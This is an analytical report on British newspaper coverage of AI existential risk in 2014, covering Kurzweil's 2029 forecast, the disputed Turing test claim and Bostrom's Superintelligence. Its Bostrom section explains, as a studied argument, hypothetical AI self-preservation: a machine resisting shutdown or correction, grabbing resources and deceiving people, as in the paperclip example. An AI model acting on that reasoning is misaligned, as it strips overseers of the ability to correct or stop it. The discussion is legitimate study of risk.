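# The Guardian and Observer on AI risk in 2014

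## How much the papers wrote about AI in 2014, and in what terms

The Guardian is a British daily newspaper, and in 2014 the Observer was its Sunday sister paper. The two shared a website, so counts of "Guardian" articles from it include the Observer's. That year both papers reported the idea that advanced artificial intelligence might endanger humanity, mostly through a few prominent stories: a profile of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, by then a director of engineering at Google; the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*; and warnings from the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking.

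The stories use the same few terms. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. People who see such a risk in AI are usually thinking of superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. One proposed route to it is an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves itself and each improvement speeds up the next. The singularity is the predicted point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and change becomes extremely fast. Hawking used the phrase "full artificial intelligence" for machines that match or surpass humans, as opposed to the limited AI of 2014.

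The figures below come from researchers who counted Guardian articles as part of larger studies, none of which was designed to describe the Guardian and Observer in 2014. For some of the best-known pieces, including the Kurzweil profile and an October report on Musk, the evidence is second-hand, from people who listed, discussed or replied to the articles.

### Sixty-eight articles

The closest look at the 2014 coverage is Sean Jones's master's project at the University of Alberta, *Reading risk in online news articles about artificial intelligence* (2015). Jones tried to reproduce what a reader would have found by searching four newspaper sites for 2014 items containing the full phrase "artificial intelligence". He left out letters to the editor, videos, film listings and obituaries. He chose one paper per country by online readership: the New York Times, the Sydney Morning Herald, the Toronto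 Star and the Guardian. BBC News had the largest online readership in Britain, but he excluded it because the other three had all begun as newspapers.

The searches returned 340 articles, which Jones read in three rounds. He first set aside unsuitable items, then separated articles with significant content about AI from those that merely mentioned it. In the third round, he picked out the articles he called "content rich", which contained long arguments about the good or bad outcomes AI might have. This process, known as content analysis, involves systematically sorting and counting the content of a set of texts. It left 105 articles.

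| Newspaper | Articles found | Duplicates | Content rich | Content rich, share of all found | Share without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian (with Observer) | 68 | 0 | 34 | 50% | 50% |
| New York Times | 130 | 1 | 28 | 22% | 22% |
| Sydney Morning Herald | 114 | 13 | 34 | 30% | 34% |
| Toronto Star | 28 | 10 | 9 | 32% | 50% |

The Guardian site carried fewer articles than the New York and Sydney papers, but a larger share of them contained an argument about AI. Much of the New York Times list consists of game reviews and articles about IBM's earnings and films. The contrast with Toronto mostly disappears once duplicates are removed, though nine articles are too few to support a firm conclusion. The coverage was modest, at thirty-four substantial pieces in the year, or about one every eleven days across the two newspapers.

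### The year in headlines

Jones's appendix lists all 68 Guardian items by date. The main events were these:

- **January.** Google buys DeepMind, a British AI startup, for £400m. Three articles follow in two days, none of which Jones marked for close reading.
- **22 February.** The Kurzweil profile appears under the headline "Are the robots about to rise?", and with it a second piece naming 2029 as the year when robots will be able to outsmart their makers.
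- **April.** The site reviews *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about AI.
- **9–13 June.** Ten articles cover a claim that a computer has passed the Turing test.
- **18 June.** Musk says he invested in DeepMind over "Terminator" fears.
- **August.** A piece on the 10th promises that AI "will not turn into a Frankenstein monster". One on the 30th introduces scientists who work on killer viruses, "rogue AI and the paperclip apocalypse".
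- **27 October.** "Elon Musk: artificial intelligence is our biggest existential threat".
- **November.** *The Imitation Game*, a film about Alan Turing, brings four articles on Turing and wartime codebreaking. On the 29th comes "Artificial intelligence: how clever do we want our machines to be?"
- **December.** An article on the 3rd argues against stalling technological progress "despite its threat to humanity". A week later Google's Eric Schmidt calls worries about AI normal but "misguided".

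On a generous reading, eleven of the 68 headlines raise the question of whether machines will overtake or endanger people, and three of those dispute the worry. Neither Hawking's name nor Bostrom's appears in any of them. The papers may still have covered both men, because a headline leaves out most of what an article says and Jones's search could only return pieces containing the full phrase. But judging by the headlines, a casual reader of the site in 2014 would probably have connected the danger with Musk, Google and robots.

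The Turing test claim in June brought more articles than any other event on the list. Turing proposed in 1950 to judge a machine by whether people could tell its typed conversation from a human's. The June story began with a University of Reading press release, *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), which announced that a program named Eugene Goostman had passed "for the very first time". Eugene posed as a 13-year-old boy. At an event at the Royal Society in London, 33% of the 30 judges took it for a human after five-minute keyboard chats. The organisers had set the pass mark at 30%. The university at first called the program a "supercomputer" and later corrected this.

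AI researchers objected at once. Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* reports the objections of Murray Shanahan, a professor in its computing department. Shanahan argued that the 30% figure was Turing's forecast of how well machines would do by the year 2000, not a pass mark. Turing's actual standard was that the interrogator should be wrong as often as in a parlour game of telling a man from a woman. Shanahan also thought five minutes was far too short, and pointed out that a chatbot called PARRY had fooled 48% of psychiatrists in 1972. He thought that presenting the program as a Ukrainian teenager bent the rules further, because it excused the program's limited ability to communicate. *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), a blog post hosted by Harvard, points out that the judges identified the program correctly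 almost 70% of the time. Luke Hunsberger, a computer scientist who served as a judge, told the blog's author that the five minutes covered two conversations at once, and estimated that a judge might manage four or five exchanges with each partner.

The busiest week for AI on the Guardian's site came from a weak result, the claim that a chatbot had passed the Turing test. Techdirt's *No, A 'Supercomputer' Did NOT Pass The Turing Test* listed the Guardian among the outlets that had repeated the claim, citing its headline "Computer simulating 13-year-old boy becomes first to pass Turing test". The criticism is fair but incomplete, because the Guardian also reported the same day, going by the dates in Jones's appendix, that scientists disputed the result. Two days later it ran a piece headlined "Claims that the Turing test has been passed are nonsense". The papers also used the story to raise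 the fate of humanity, with the headlines "are we all doomed now?" and "should we be worried?", though at least the first was presumably a joke.

### Competition, nature, artifice

In media research, a frame is the angle from which a story defines a problem, its causes and its remedies. Jones found three frames in the content-rich articles, and a single article could use more than one.

Jones thought competition was the most common frame. It covers autonomous weapons, cyberwar and the loss of jobs to machines, all of which the articles describe in the language of war between rivals. His Guardian examples include the headline "Google's robot army in action" and a line from 29 November about the "first casualties" becoming clear. He also quotes a warning from 30 August that the faster a bad guy can act, the further behind the good guys will be. The rival is often China, but in the Guardian's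 headlines it is Google. Jones reads the Kurzweil headline this way, with a technology company where a foreign enemy would once have been. The remedy in this frame is to get better AI before the other side does.

The frame of nature concerns whether something made by humans belongs in the natural order. Jones includes self-driving cars, robot carers and the question, popular after the film *Her*, of whether people might fall in love with software. He noticed that journalists in these articles credited advances to the machines rather than to the researchers who built them, which makes the technology seem to develop by itself. They also tended to list the new feats near the top and the remaining limits near the end.

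The third frame, artifice, covers fiction, magic and faith. Jones struggled to find an article that didn't mention a film, and the films were nearly always about machines that kill, enslave or replace people. He also includes religious language, such as a Guardian writer's wish on 3 December that research should "proceed serenely with the angels", and the language of trickery used about the Turing test. His main Guardian example of trickery is from 9 June, when a writer argued that the best way to pass for human is to imitate human weaknesses, and that the winners of Turing tests will therefore remain "the least scary output of artificial intelligence research".

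### Was the coverage "anti-technology"?

Jones concludes that the coverage discouraged debate because it was both "anti-technology" and "techno-determinist". Techno-determinism is the belief that technology sets its own course and society has to follow. Jones's conclusion seems too strong for the Guardian's coverage.

The sentence of 9 June reads most naturally as reassurance that chatbots that win contests are nothing to be afraid of, although Jones says that describing AI as a trick discredits the scientists involved. It is sceptical of one particular stunt, and Shanahan, who was hardly against technology, was sceptical of that stunt for similar reasons. Judging by their headlines, several other pieces that Jones marked for close reading also suggest that the newspaper was not anti-technology. They include the Frankenstein article, the December article against stalling progress, the report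 of Schmidt's dismissal, and an article of 11 June that told readers not to believe the hype because nobody had created true AI yet.

Jones coded alone, as he acknowledged, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have found the same frames. He gives no count for any frame, so "most prevalent" is an impression. He also treats the four papers as one body. All his quotations about China come from the Sydney and New York papers, and his discussion of the nature frame doesn't quote the Guardian. It's quite possible that the Guardian differed from the group, but the study can't show whether it did.

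His choice of material probably pushed in the same direction. Jones kept only articles that argued about outcomes, which excluded most of the routine coverage of takeovers, gadgets and driverless cars, so his verdict applies to 105 of the 340 articles. He also left out letters, where readers answer back. He did not search for the abbreviation "AI" because it would have returned too many results, so he missed an unknown number of articles of unknown character.

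The quotations still support Jones's description of the language, with its military vocabulary and constant references to films. Both matter for existential risk in particular, because a reader who meets the idea through *The Terminator* will picture a robot that hates people. Jones's frames don't show whether the Guardian also explained the actual argument for worrying.

### 2014 in the longer run

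Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, studied more articles but relied less on reading them. They collected 3,098 articles published between January 2010 and May 2021 in the Guardian, the New York Times and two technology outlets, Wired and Gizmodo. The Guardian supplied 1,249 of them, or 40%. They searched for "AI" as well as "artificial intelligence", and included only articles that used one of the terms at least twice, or once in the title or summary. A program then grouped the articles by the words they had in common. Two people checked a random sample of 210 and mostly agreed with the program's results.

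AI coverage was growing fast in 2014. It nearly quadrupled in the four outlets between 2010 and 2015, and kept rising until 2018. The range of subjects also widened. Until about 2013 AI appeared mainly as a research topic or a cultural theme, and after that it turned up in stories about business, cars, medicine and war. Coverage of regulation came later still, with articles on governance rising from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019. Guardian readers in 2014 were therefore seeing warnings about AI some years before the papers had much policy to report.

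Nguyen and Hekman's measure of tone gives another reason to doubt Jones's verdict. On a scale where negative numbers mean more critical language, the Guardian averaged −0.02 over the decade, close to neutral, compared with −0.15 for the New York Times and 0.32 for Gizmodo. A ten-year average is weak evidence about any single year, however. They also describe the Guardian as progressive and left-leaning, which is hard to reconcile with Jones's expectation that his four large outlets would be "primarily conservative in approach".

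Their study barely covers fear of AI itself, though. To find mentions of risk, they built a dictionary of words linked to four dangers: biased data, surveillance, cybercrime and cyberwar, and disinformation. More than half of the articles mentioned at least one. But an article about a superintelligence that wipes out humanity would not count unless it also mentioned something like privacy or fake news. Existential risk is also not one of the fourteen groups the program found. Articles about it may well have ended up in the largest, "Robots in Culture", whose most typical words include "robot", "science" and "fiction". So the finding that coverage grew more critical over the decade is no evidence that fear of a machine takeover grew too.

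Searching for the fear by name can miss relevant articles. For *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, a University of Nottingham blog post, Nerlich (2023) searched a news database for British press articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk", and found about 200 from 2007 to June 2023. Kurzweil's name doesn't appear in her results after 2007, even though the Observer published a long profile of him in February 2014. This is probably because the profile didn't use the phrase "existential risk", which is more typical of Bostrom than of Kurzweil.

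A search for "existential risk" would miss an article that used only "existential threat", the wording in the Guardian's October headline on Musk's warning. Nerlich quotes the remark from the Times of August 2015, and most of her account of that year's louder warnings consists of things Musk and Hawking had said in 2014. Under 2014, she lists an article in the Independent by Hawking and three other scientists, and the publication of Bostrom's book, but nothing from the Guardian or the Observer. She presents the survey as preliminary, and it is useful as that, but it would be misleading as a measure of how much a newspaper worried its readers in a given year.

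*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared reporting on AI risks in six countries. The Guardian published 803 of the 2,114 British articles in its sample, or 38%, and the Telegraph came next with 288. The sample runs from January 2022 to October 2024, however, and the researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had links to, because the rest had vanished or sat behind paywalls and sign-up pages. That favours a free site like the Guardian over a paper that charges, like the Times. The sample also covers any harm from AI, from lost jobs to deepfakes. One category, which appears in 19% of the British articles, includes both AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes and ordinary software that fails to work properly.

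## The Observer's profile of Ray Kurzweil at Google, February 2014

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor who by 2014 was better known for his predictions than for his inventions. According to The Japan Times' *Computers to top humans by 2029* (2014), he had built the first flatbed scanner, the first program that could recognise a typeface and the first text-to-speech synthesiser. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. He also popularised the idea of the singularity and looked forward to it. Jones notes that Kurzweil expected it to bring extraordinary growth for humankind, while Bostrom warned that it could be an existential risk.

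Kurzweil announced in December 2012 that he was joining Google to work on machine learning and language processing, as Robohub's *Roadmap for creating Singooglarity?* (2013) reported. He had been discussing AI with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who told him to "do it here" and offered him independence and Google's resources. insideHPC's *Kurzweil* (2014), a short notice of the Observer profile, gives his one-line brief as helping to bring natural language understanding to Google, which meant getting computers to interpret the meaning of a sentence as well as recognise its words.

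Carole Cadwalladr's profile appeared in the Observer on 22 February 2014, fourteen months after Kurzweil's appointment. The appointment was still newsworthy because of the companies Google had been buying. Naughton (2013), in the Observer column *Google's robotics drive*, counted eight robotics companies that Google had bought within a year. The latest was Boston Dynamics, which had developed most of its machines on military contracts. Its four-legged robot BigDog could carry 340lb over rubble and recover its balance after a kick. Google then bought DeepMind in January 2014. It had also hired Geoffrey Hinton, the leading expert on neural networks, which are programs loosely modelled on the brain.

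### A search engine that reads

Kurzweil told the Observer that he wanted to base search on what language means. He said that someone who writes an article has something to say, but "the computers are not picking up on that". He wanted them to read everything on the web and every page of every book, and then answer people's questions in conversation.

Kurzweil compared his plans with Watson, the IBM program that had beaten the champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. *Ray Kurzweil Talks Google's Big Plans For Artificial Intelligence*, a summary that Nerval's Lobster posted on the technology forum Slashdot, quotes him calling Watson "a pretty weak reader on each page" that had nonetheless read 200 million pages of Wikipedia. At Google he meant to have a computer read tens of billions. In *Silicon Valley Sharknado*, the New York Times columnist Maureen Dowd (2014) repeats his example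 of what Watson missed. It didn't understand that if John sells his red Volvo to Mary, the car is now hers.

Kurzweil forecast that by 2029 computers would understand what people say, learn from experience, make jokes, tell stories and even flirt. Accounts differ on how clever this would make them. Kurzweil had been saying for years that a computer would pass the Turing test in 2029. In June 2014 he told a conference that computers would be "at human levels" in 15 years, according to Devlin's Times article *Search engines will be able to flirt with users by 2029* (2014). Dowd also has computers matching people in 2029 and overtaking them at the singularity in 2045. But The Japan Times has them "cleverer than humans" by 2029, and The Independent's *Robots will be smarter than us all by 2029* has them outsmarting "even the most intelligent humans". Kurzweil most likely meant that computers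 would match people in 2029, and the news stories mostly left out the sixteen years he put between that and the singularity.

A Press Trust of India report, published in Business Standard as *Computers will outsmart humans by 2029* (2014), shares several sentences almost word for word with The Japan Times's story. Both probably draw on the shorter news story that the Observer ran beside the profile. They show that the forecast spread from London to Tokyo and Delhi within two days, but they aren't independent, so they can't be used to confirm one another.

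### Why 2029?

Kurzweil bases his confidence on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technology improves exponentially. Business Insider quotes his usual illustration that thirty steps of one get you to 30, while thirty doublings get you to about a billion.

His real-life example is the Human Genome Project, which set out to identify all the genes in human DNA. He recalled in The Christian Science Monitor's *Expect exponential progress* that halfway through the project, researchers had collected only 1% of the genome. That looked like failure, but the amount of data was doubling every year. At that rate, the project would reach 64% after six more years and finish in about seven, with more than a third of the work done in the last year. In a talk summarised by the Long Now Foundation (2005), Kurzweil argued that people go wrong because they mistake a short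 stretch of such a curve for a straight line.

In the same talk he applied the idea to progress in general, saying that its rate doubles every ten years or so and that the next century would therefore bring as much change as the last 20,000 years. That figure roughly follows if the first decade brings 20 years of change at today's pace and each later decade brings twice as much as the one before. The ten decades then add up to 20,460 years of change, about half of it in the final decade.

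The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on knowing the total. Biologists knew roughly how much DNA there was to sequence, so they knew what 1% meant. With intelligence, nobody in 2014 knew how many doublings of computing power it would take to get from a search engine to a mind, or whether computing power was the right thing to measure.

Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, pressed this second point two weeks after the profile, in Robohub's *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* (2014). He thought Kurzweil was "profoundly wrong". He argued that Moore's law, by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would not help, because computing power is only a raw material, like the marble for a cathedral, which nobody can build without a design and the skill to carry it out. Winfield also argued that human intelligence depends on having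 a body, and that a robot with an adult's potential might still need years of growing up, which left little time before 2029.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had already made a similar case against the 2045 date. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, he argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To write that software, people would have to understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate it, or create an equivalent from scratch. Allen thought science would have to accelerate massively for people to understand the brain well enough by 2045.

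Winfield's analogy holds up better as logic than as a forecast. The New Republic's *The Prophet* traces programs such as ChatGPT to "connectionist" blueprints of the 1950s and 60s, which treat intelligence as the product of a web of simple connections. A rough design had therefore existed for decades, and one thing researchers lacked was computing power, the marble in Winfield's analogy. They also had to improve the design a great deal, so Kurzweil's curve explains only part of the progress. But by 2026 every leading chatbot could handle the example of John selling his Volvo, without first being given a body.

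### Where the danger came in

The profile's headline, "Are the robots about to rise? Google's new director of engineering thinks so…", suggests an uprising, but no account of the interview has Kurzweil predicting one. He expected people to merge with the machines, which is probably why he was so cheerful about being overtaken. The Week's *Get ready for Singularity*, a column by Edie Lush, quotes a line he wrote in 2003 about non-biological intelligence merging with our brains by 2030. The Japan Times mentions the idea only in a remark that men and machines will "supposedly converge".

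The Independent says in its headline that Kurzweil warns robots will be "smarter than us all". The article contains no warning and ends by looking forward to robots that can "joke, learn and yes, even flirt".

Jones read the Observer's headline as presenting a technology company as the threat, but accounts of the piece only partly support that reading. They do emphasise Google's size. insideHPC mentions a billion daily users and a "knowledge graph" of 800 million concepts, and The Japan Times describes a search engine "that knows us better than we know ourselves", being developed by a company that also owns a maker of military robots. Observer readers had some reason to find that sinister, since Naughton had written in the paper on 29 December that Edward Snowden's leaks about government surveillance showed Google and others to be "knowingly or unknowingly, complicit in spying on us".

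But none of the accounts describes Cadwalladr or anyone she spoke to as calling Google a danger, and none mentions human extinction. The accounts are short, and the long profile may well have quoted a doubter they left out. Still, if it had contained a striking warning about the end of humanity, at least one of them would probably have included it.

### How people took it

Lush spent much of a week exploring Kurzweil's world after reading the interview, and found it "pretty eye-opening". She took 2029 to be the year computers gain consciousness, by which she meant making their own decisions. Most of her column is about links between brains and machines, such as a brain implant that reduces epileptic seizures and sensors that let a paralysed woman steer a robot arm by thought. It ends with a passage on cameras that record your whole day and search engines that answer before you ask, followed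 by the hashtag "#Scaredyet?". If she meant the hashtag seriously, she feared machines having too much information about us.

The summary on Slashdot drew 254 comments, many of them scornful. One reader thought Google had hired a "crackpot" for the publicity. Others attributed Kurzweil's forecasts to his fear of death, or read him as they would a science fiction writer. Another called the purchase of DeepMind, which later built Google's Gemini models, a colossal folly and said the company had "done nothing worthwhile".

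A few commenters under one news report of the interview discussed the argument for existential risk, which is missing from all the news reports themselves. One asked why an AI would want to grow or even survive, since those desires probably come from biology, and suggested that a former search engine might care more about ad clicks. Another replied that any strong AI must have human values at its core, or we could "wind up extinct by paperclip", a reference to a thought experiment about a machine that pursues the harmless-sounding goal of making paperclips until nothing else is left. The first commenter doubted that anyone could program something as vague as human values. They pointed out that a machine told to keep everyone safe and happy might lock us all in cages and feed us opiates.

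Dowd's column of 8 July placed Kurzweil in a darker context. She opened with rampaging robots and Musk's talk of "scary outcomes", and described Kurzweil as running a "Manhattan project". But the most substantial critic she quoted was the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who didn't believe in thinking machines. Lanier said that nobody understood brains well enough to build one, and that Silicon Valley had produced only "a giant mash-up of real brains". Translation software, for example, takes matching phrases from the work of human translators, who don't get paid for it. Lanier joked that the only person with a secure job would be Larry Page. Jones read Dowd's headline the same way as the Observer's, and that reading fits Dowd's column much better than it fits what we know of Cadwalladr's.

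### Naughton and the self-driving car

The Observer had already published a more careful argument about Kurzweil's ideas in John Naughton's column "Thinking about the unthinkable", which Naughton (2012) posted on his blog on 2 December 2012 as that morning's column. It concerned Google's self-driving car, a Toyota Prius with $250,000 worth of sensors and computing equipment, which had covered about half a million miles without an accident. Naughton thought this meant that "our assumptions about the potential of computers" needed urgent revision, though not necessarily that the singularity was near.

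Naughton explained why in a later blog post, *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles*. He recalled that in 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had used driving as a prime example of what computers could not easily do. A driver turning across traffic has to make sense of many images and sounds at once, and nobody knew how to write that skill down as rules. Naughton would have agreed with them at the time, but Google's engineers went on to build a car that could drive itself.

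This argument does not depend on a growth curve or a predicted date. If informed people thought a task was beyond computers and were wrong, their other judgements of that kind deserve less trust. Naughton overstated the evidence in 2012, when he inferred that robotic cars were "far safer" than human drivers. In a later post, he acknowledged that a person had always been on hand to take over and that the car had trouble in the rain. He also considered exponential growth, but drew only the same modest conclusion from it. Peripatetic Patter's *google this* (2013) quotes his robotics column as saying that computing power had doubled every 18 months since 1956. That makes 38 doublings, or growth of about 275 billion times.

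### The forecast in December 2026

Kurzweil has kept to his date of 2029. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, describes him assuring an audience that people who were still alive in five years could live for five hundred. He admitted that dying before 2029 "would be a setback", but said robots could later scan his frozen corpse and bring back a version of him.

In 2014 Kurzweil told the Observer that he was "pretty much at the median of what AI experts think", and the news reports repeated the claim without checking it. Other forecasters' views have changed a lot since then. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slow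 AI progress. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That test is harder than Kurzweil's, and the date is earlier than his 2029. One group's forecast doesn't settle what the median expert thinks, but Kurzweil's date no longer looks reckless.

Much of what Kurzweil listed has already happened. Chatbots hold conversations, tell stories, joke and flirt, and people use them much as he wanted to use search. Whether they match people overall depends on which abilities you count, as Winfield said it would. Lush's version of the forecast, that computers will become conscious, is the hardest to check because there is still no agreed test for consciousness.

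## Reviews and discussion of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence

Kurzweil mostly forecast when machines would overtake people, but Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, was more concerned with what they would do afterwards. His *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* came out in Britain on 3 July 2014. The book is hard to summarise in a newspaper. Bostrom wrote it as if for his younger self, who had studied physics, mathematical logic and neuroscience. Paul Thorn, who reviewed it for the journal *Minds and Machines*, thought it best suited to readers with some training in philosophy, though he expected others to follow the main arguments.

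### The argument

Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*, follows the book's order, as Thorn does. In outline, Bostrom argues that:

1. Machines may come to exceed human intelligence. Engineers can copy software, edit it and give it more memory, and they can't do any of that with a brain.
2. The change may be fast, because a machine that is good at AI research can help to improve itself.
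3. A highly intelligent machine could have almost any final goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
4. Most final goals give a machine reasons to protect itself, keep its goal unchanged, become more capable and acquire resources. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis.
5. People therefore have to get the goal right before the machine is powerful. Afterwards it would have a reason to resist correction, and the means to do so.

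Bostrom thought human-level machines had a fairly good chance of arriving by the middle of the century, but might come much sooner or much later.

Bostrom bases his claim about speed on a formula. A machine's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort going into improving it ("optimization power") divided by how hard it is to improve ("recalcitrance"). While human researchers supply the effort, it depends little on the machine's intelligence. Past what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the machine supplies most of the effort, so the effort grows with its intelligence. If the difficulty then stays the same, each doubling of intelligence doubles the rate of progress, and growth is exponential. If the difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and progress is steady. The case for an explosion therefore depends heavily on how quickly the difficulty rises, which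 nobody knew in 2014.

The orthogonality thesis depends on Bostrom's definition of intelligence, which is roughly the ability to achieve goals. This definition doesn't restrict what the goals are. Brundage gives the example of someone as clever as Einstein whose only ambition is to count the blades of grass in a yard. Such a person would be surprising, but the idea isn't contradictory, and a machine's designers don't have to give it human ambitions.

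Instrumental convergence explains why an odd goal could be dangerous. Whatever a machine's goal, it will probably achieve less if it is switched off and more if it has extra money, computers and raw materials. It could therefore have reason to resist shutdown and gather resources without fearing death or enjoying power.

Bostrom argues against building the machine first and correcting its goal if it misbehaves. The Oxford Martin School website quotes him as saying that "when dumb, smarter is safer; when smart, smarter is more dangerous." A weak robot has fewer accidents as it gets cleverer, so its makers relax, but a powerful machine with the wrong goal gets better at pursuing it. The school's book summary, *Superintelligence* (2014), compares our position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas, though we have one advantage in that we get to move first.

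### The paperclip factory

Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligent machine that runs a paperclip factory and is told to make as many paperclips as it can. It buys steel and builds more factories. It improves its own design, since a cleverer machine will find better ways of making paperclips. It stops people from switching it off, because that would mean fewer paperclips. Eventually it runs out of steel and turns to other sources of atoms, including humans. Thorn describes the same thing happening with a machine whose only goal is to calculate pi. That goal requires no physical product, but more computers would let the machine calculate more digits.

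Bostrom argued that asking for only a million paperclips would not solve the problem, because a machine that reasons well would never be completely certain that it had made a million. It might have miscounted, or its sensors might be faulty. Making a few more would slightly raise the chance that it had succeeded, so it would carry on.

Using the Earth's resources to remove a tiny doubt wouldn't be a waste for this machine, because its goal gives it no other use for them. The example is more open to the objection that it assumes engineers would give such a powerful machine one crude goal. In 2014 programs had crude goals because they did narrow jobs, such as sorting pictures. But more humane instructions can also go wrong. Brundage cites Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, who said that an AI with orders to keep people "safe and happy" might seal everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips.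 Commenters on the Kurzweil interview had used nearly the same example.

Another objection is that a machine stupid enough to turn the world into paperclips isn't superintelligent. Ordinary people balance many goals, so a machine that can't would be worse than us in an important way. This is partly a disagreement about what "superintelligent" means. A machine better than any human at planning, engineering and persuasion would be dangerous whatever we called it. It might also understand human values perfectly well without acting on them, just as a con artist can understand honesty and still deceive people.

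### Sandberg's five threats

Much of this argument reached Guardian readers on 21 July, less than three weeks after the book came out, in Anders Sandberg's *The five biggest threats to human existence* (2014). The article listed nuclear war, bioengineered pandemics, superintelligence, nanotechnology and "unknown unknowns". The Conversation's *From human extinction to super intelligence, two futurists explain* identifies Sandberg as a researcher at Bostrom's institute. His article wasn't a response to the book, since the Oxford Martin School's list of press coverage already lists it under May.

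In the text the Guardian ran, Sandberg explains that software could improve very quickly because it can run on faster computers or more of them. He describes the intelligence explosion and warns that intelligence alone won't make a machine behave morally. He adds that people would struggle to tell a machine what they value, because their values are complicated and they express them badly.

Sandberg leaves out instrumental convergence. He warns of disaster if the goals are "badly set", but he doesn't explain why a machine with a harmless-looking goal would want more resources or resist being switched off. A reader could reasonably conclude that the remedy was to avoid giving machines harmful goals and to be ready to switch them off. He also doesn't say that people must solve the problem before such a machine exists, although he does say that nobody knows which precautions would work.

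Sandberg was also more doubtful about superintelligence than newspaper readers might expect from a colleague of Bostrom's. Of the risks on his list, he called it "the one most likely to either be massive or just a mirage". He gave it no probability, but he estimated the chance of nuclear war, which he considered the biggest threat, at roughly one in 200 a year. He assumed that a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis would occur every 69 years and have a one-in-three chance of ending in war.

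Jones's list of Guardian articles from 2014 omits this piece, even though Sandberg uses the phrase "artificial intelligence" in it. The list also omits the paper's review of Bostrom's book. Jones's harsh verdict on the coverage is therefore not based on either article.

### Musk recommends the book

On 3 August, thirteen days after Sandberg's article appeared, Elon Musk tweeted that *Superintelligence* was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) also quotes a second tweet from that day, in which Musk hoped that humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" but thought it increasingly probable that they were. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

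The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* reports that people shared or liked the recommendation thousands of times. ABC News covered it the next day in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (Newcomb, 2014). The book wasn't due out in the United States until September, so many Americans must have first heard of it as the book that had frightened Musk. He later gave $10 million for AI safety research, and according to Brundage, $1.5 million of that was to go to a centre led by Bostrom.

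The tweets brought the book a much larger audience but contained none of its reasoning. Musk was talking about AI, but Pasick's headline uses "robots". The International Business Times article *Elon Musk* says the book "involves a robot uprising", which is close to the opposite of Bostrom's point, since the paperclip machine carries out its instructions rather than rebelling against them.

Brundage thought such mischaracterisations were common. He complained in particular about opinion pieces that tried to refute Musk and others by listing things that current AI couldn't do. Bostrom had already granted that highly intelligent machines might be decades away, but he argued that research on making them safe should start early because it might take decades too. However, Brundage's two examples come from Gigaom and Business Insider, and he doesn't accuse the Guardian. None of the Guardian's August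 headlines on Jones's list mentions the tweets, though Musk's October remark had its own headline.

### An August dissent, and the scientific A-team

A week later, the Guardian's site published a rebuttal by Alan Winfield, the roboticist who had disputed Kurzweil's date. In *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein's monster*, Winfield (2014) disagreed with "doomsayers" who expect machines to become ever cleverer, like Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. According to the Guardian's summary, he thought people should be cautious but could stay in control. In September his article was still the top story on *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2014), the Guardian's page for its coverage of the subject.

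Winfield's most interesting point was about priorities. In *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis*, an extract from his argument published by Robohub, Winfield (2014) accuses people worried about the singularity of singling out one speculative possibility and neglecting climate change and bioterrorism. He asks the reader to imagine that someone invents faster-than-light travel within a century. After hearing enough frightening scenarios about its misuse, he suggests, the reader would want to stop all research on it immediately.

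The comparison is weaker than it looks, because faster-than-light travel would break the known laws of physics, whereas human brains prove that those laws allow at least human-level intelligence. DeepMind, which Google had recently bought, was already trying to build such intelligence. Thorn argues more generally that we ought to take Bostrom's warnings seriously because the probabilities are hard to estimate and the stakes are enormous. On its own, that argument could justify worrying about almost anything, as Winfield might well have replied. It needs some positive reason to expect trouble. The argument about goals is supposed to provide that reason, and Skynet is a poor substitute for it.

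Andrew Martin's long feature of 30 August was more serious about existential risk than its headline, which mentioned a "scientific A-team" and a "paperclip apocalypse" and which Jones read as combative. The feature was about the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, whose founders, according to the summary under the headline, "may be all that stands between us and global catastrophe". They were the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In *Existential Risk*, a Cambridge lecture from that February, Price, Rees and Tallinn (2014) had stated a more modest aim, that a fraction of humanity's talent should go into ensuring that we survive.

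Martin interviewed all three, along with the economist Partha Dasgupta. The piece covered AI alongside engineered viruses, weapons that people could print at home, and attempts to cool the planet that might do great harm if they suddenly stopped, among other dangers. This range fairly reflected the centre's interests and Sandberg's list.

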